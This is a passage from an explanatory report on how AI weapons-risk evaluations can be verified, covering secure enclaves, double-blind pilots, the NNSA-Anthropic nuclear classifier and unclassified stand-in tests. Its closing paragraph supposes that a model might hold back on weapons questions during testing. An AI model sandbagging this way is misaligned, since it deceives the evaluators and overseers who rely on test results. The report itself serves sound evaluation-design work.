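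Each side may also want to hide some of its program code. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) allows this if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that publishes a model's test score in a public log with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers could later check that the model answering them was the one that got that score. This check is harder for a weapons test, because testers want a version without refusal training, which is not the version the public uses. Schnabl and colleagues have a partial solution, in which their enclave certifies that it made a compressed model from a particular original. They suggest that the same step could cover further training.

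Their prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. Producing 100,000 tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Much of the difference came from the ordinary processors. Some graphics chips have enclaves built in, and Trask and colleagues estimate that using them adds less than 5 percent to the computing required.

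### The pilots

In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried an enclave test with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. They used GPT-2 (an old OpenAI model) and five rows from a biology dataset as public stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

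In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. The prompts covered several kinds of harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own secret prompts on harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

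Trask and colleagues, who included staff from Google and the testers, published no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini. They acknowledged gaps in the procedure. They could not restrict all of Google's code to the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source code. Google's own services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software.

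That last gap is serious because an enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested. AVERI had reason to think Google would behave well, but a weapons agency would want someone else to run the hardware.

AVERI's staff also graded the answers themselves, after decrypting them. Human grading is sensible for difficult questions, but the enclave can't prove that graders followed the agreed rules. The NNSA's tests of Claude relied on specialists too, so an enclave could certify which model they used and perhaps record their sessions, but it couldn't certify their judgment.

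A classified version would need other changes. The Energy Department would have to approve any computer that held Restricted Data, and encryption alone is unlikely to persuade it to use a commercial cloud. If the enclave were in an NNSA building, the developer would instead worry about the security of its model's weights. The pilot's model ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves.

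CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security as one reason models or test questions may have to stay confidential, but does not mention weapons tests.

An enclave might be most useful between governments. Because it releases only the score, even a government that is not allowed to receive American nuclear data could test an American model with its own secret questions. The developer might let it test a version without safeguards, since the weights would stay hidden. But that government would learn from the score how useful the model was to a weapons program, which is a good reason for the United States to refuse.

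### What such a proof leaves open

Fingerprints and enclaves can prove that the agreed test ran on the agreed model and produced the published result. They cannot prove that the questions were good, that the testers drew out the model's full ability or that the threshold was in the right place. A test that covers the wrong topics will still produce an authentic score. Brundage and colleagues think the highest level of audit, which would rule out deception by the company, is not yet feasible, and even that audit would not fix a weak test.

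In the Bayesian model, these methods mainly raise h, the probability that bad news reaches the public. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20 percent estimate of uplift. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, raising h from 0.7 to 1 lowers the estimate after a rule-out from 8 percent to 2. If the test catches only half of them, the estimate falls from 14 percent to 11. Technical proof of honesty is therefore most useful to an agency that has already shown its test to be sensitive.

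The arms control template has no good equivalent for AI models either. Inspectors can find a genuine warhead on a missile, but no AI model at the next level of ability is known to be useless to a weapons program. The nearest equivalent is a positive control.

### The NNSA and Anthropic's filter

The NNSA and Anthropic have already worked together on nuclear weapons risks without sharing everything they know. After a year of red-teaming Claude, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build its classifier, which works much like a spam filter.

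The two sides then had to test the classifier without exchanging classified information or users' chats. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall.

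These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, leaving perhaps 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4 percent. That would matter in real use, where almost every conversation about nuclear topics is harmless. Anthropic did find false alarms once the filter was running, for example when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further step, which reviewed flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

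Anthropic also had an accidental positive control. Some of its own red teamers, who did not know about the classifier, sent Claude dangerous prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged those prompts.

All of this is evidence that the filter recognises a certain kind of conversation. A rule-out has to establish how much Claude's answers would help a weapons program, and nobody graded them in this test. A filter could work perfectly whether the model gives enormous help or knows nothing useful.

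The filter also protects only conversations that pass through Anthropic's systems, so it would do nothing against a government that stole the weights. And if the NNSA left a topic off its list, the classifier and the test prompts would probably both miss it, so the high score could hide a shared error. Even so, the NNSA put part of its secret knowledge into a form that a company could use and then checked the company's work, and it could do the same for other tests.

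### Stand-in tests that anyone can repeat

An agency could also publish an unclassified test of similar skills, such as difficult problems in open physics and engineering. Outsiders could run it on any model and argue about the results. The warhead experiments already allow this kind of outside checking. Kowitt and colleagues put their circuit design online and tested part of the method on a tungsten plate, so critics can look for flaws without needing uranium.

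A stand-in is useful only if it gives the same results as the real test. Kowitt and colleagues checked their device by measuring the same uranium with a conventional digital recorder, which would reveal too much in a real inspection. The key ratio was 0.372 on their device and 0.362 on the recorder for enriched uranium, and 0.482 and 0.489 for depleted uranium. No agency or developer appears to have published a similar comparison between classified and unclassified tests of AI models.

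An agency could make one in four steps:

1. It runs the classified test on a range of models and publishes a fingerprint of the verdicts, with a random string added.
2. An outside laboratory runs the stand-in on the same versions of those models and publishes its own verdicts.
3. The agency announces how often the two tests agreed, without saying which models the classified test flagged.
4. A cleared reviewer checks the count against the sealed verdicts.

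The agency would have to report the stand-in test's detection rate as well as its overall agreement with the classified test. Suppose it tests 20 models and the classified test flags six. The stand-in flags five of those six and one other, so the tests agree on 18 of the 20. But a stand-in that never flagged anything would agree on 14. The detection rate is five out of six, and with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 42 percent. If no current model crosses the classified threshold, the agency would need positive controls to learn anything about detection.

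Stronger models also tend to do better at everything, so a stand-in might seem to predict weapons ability when it only measures general ability. The agency could check whether the stand-in predicts the classified result better than an ordinary science exam does. It would have to repeat the comparison for new generations of models. It would also have to withhold some of the stand-in's questions, because developers might train on the published ones.

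Disagreement between the two tests would also be informative. If a model did very well on the stand-in but unexpectedly badly on the classified test, it might lack some secret knowledge or be holding back on weapons questions. An agency that saw this pattern should investigate before announcing a rule-out.
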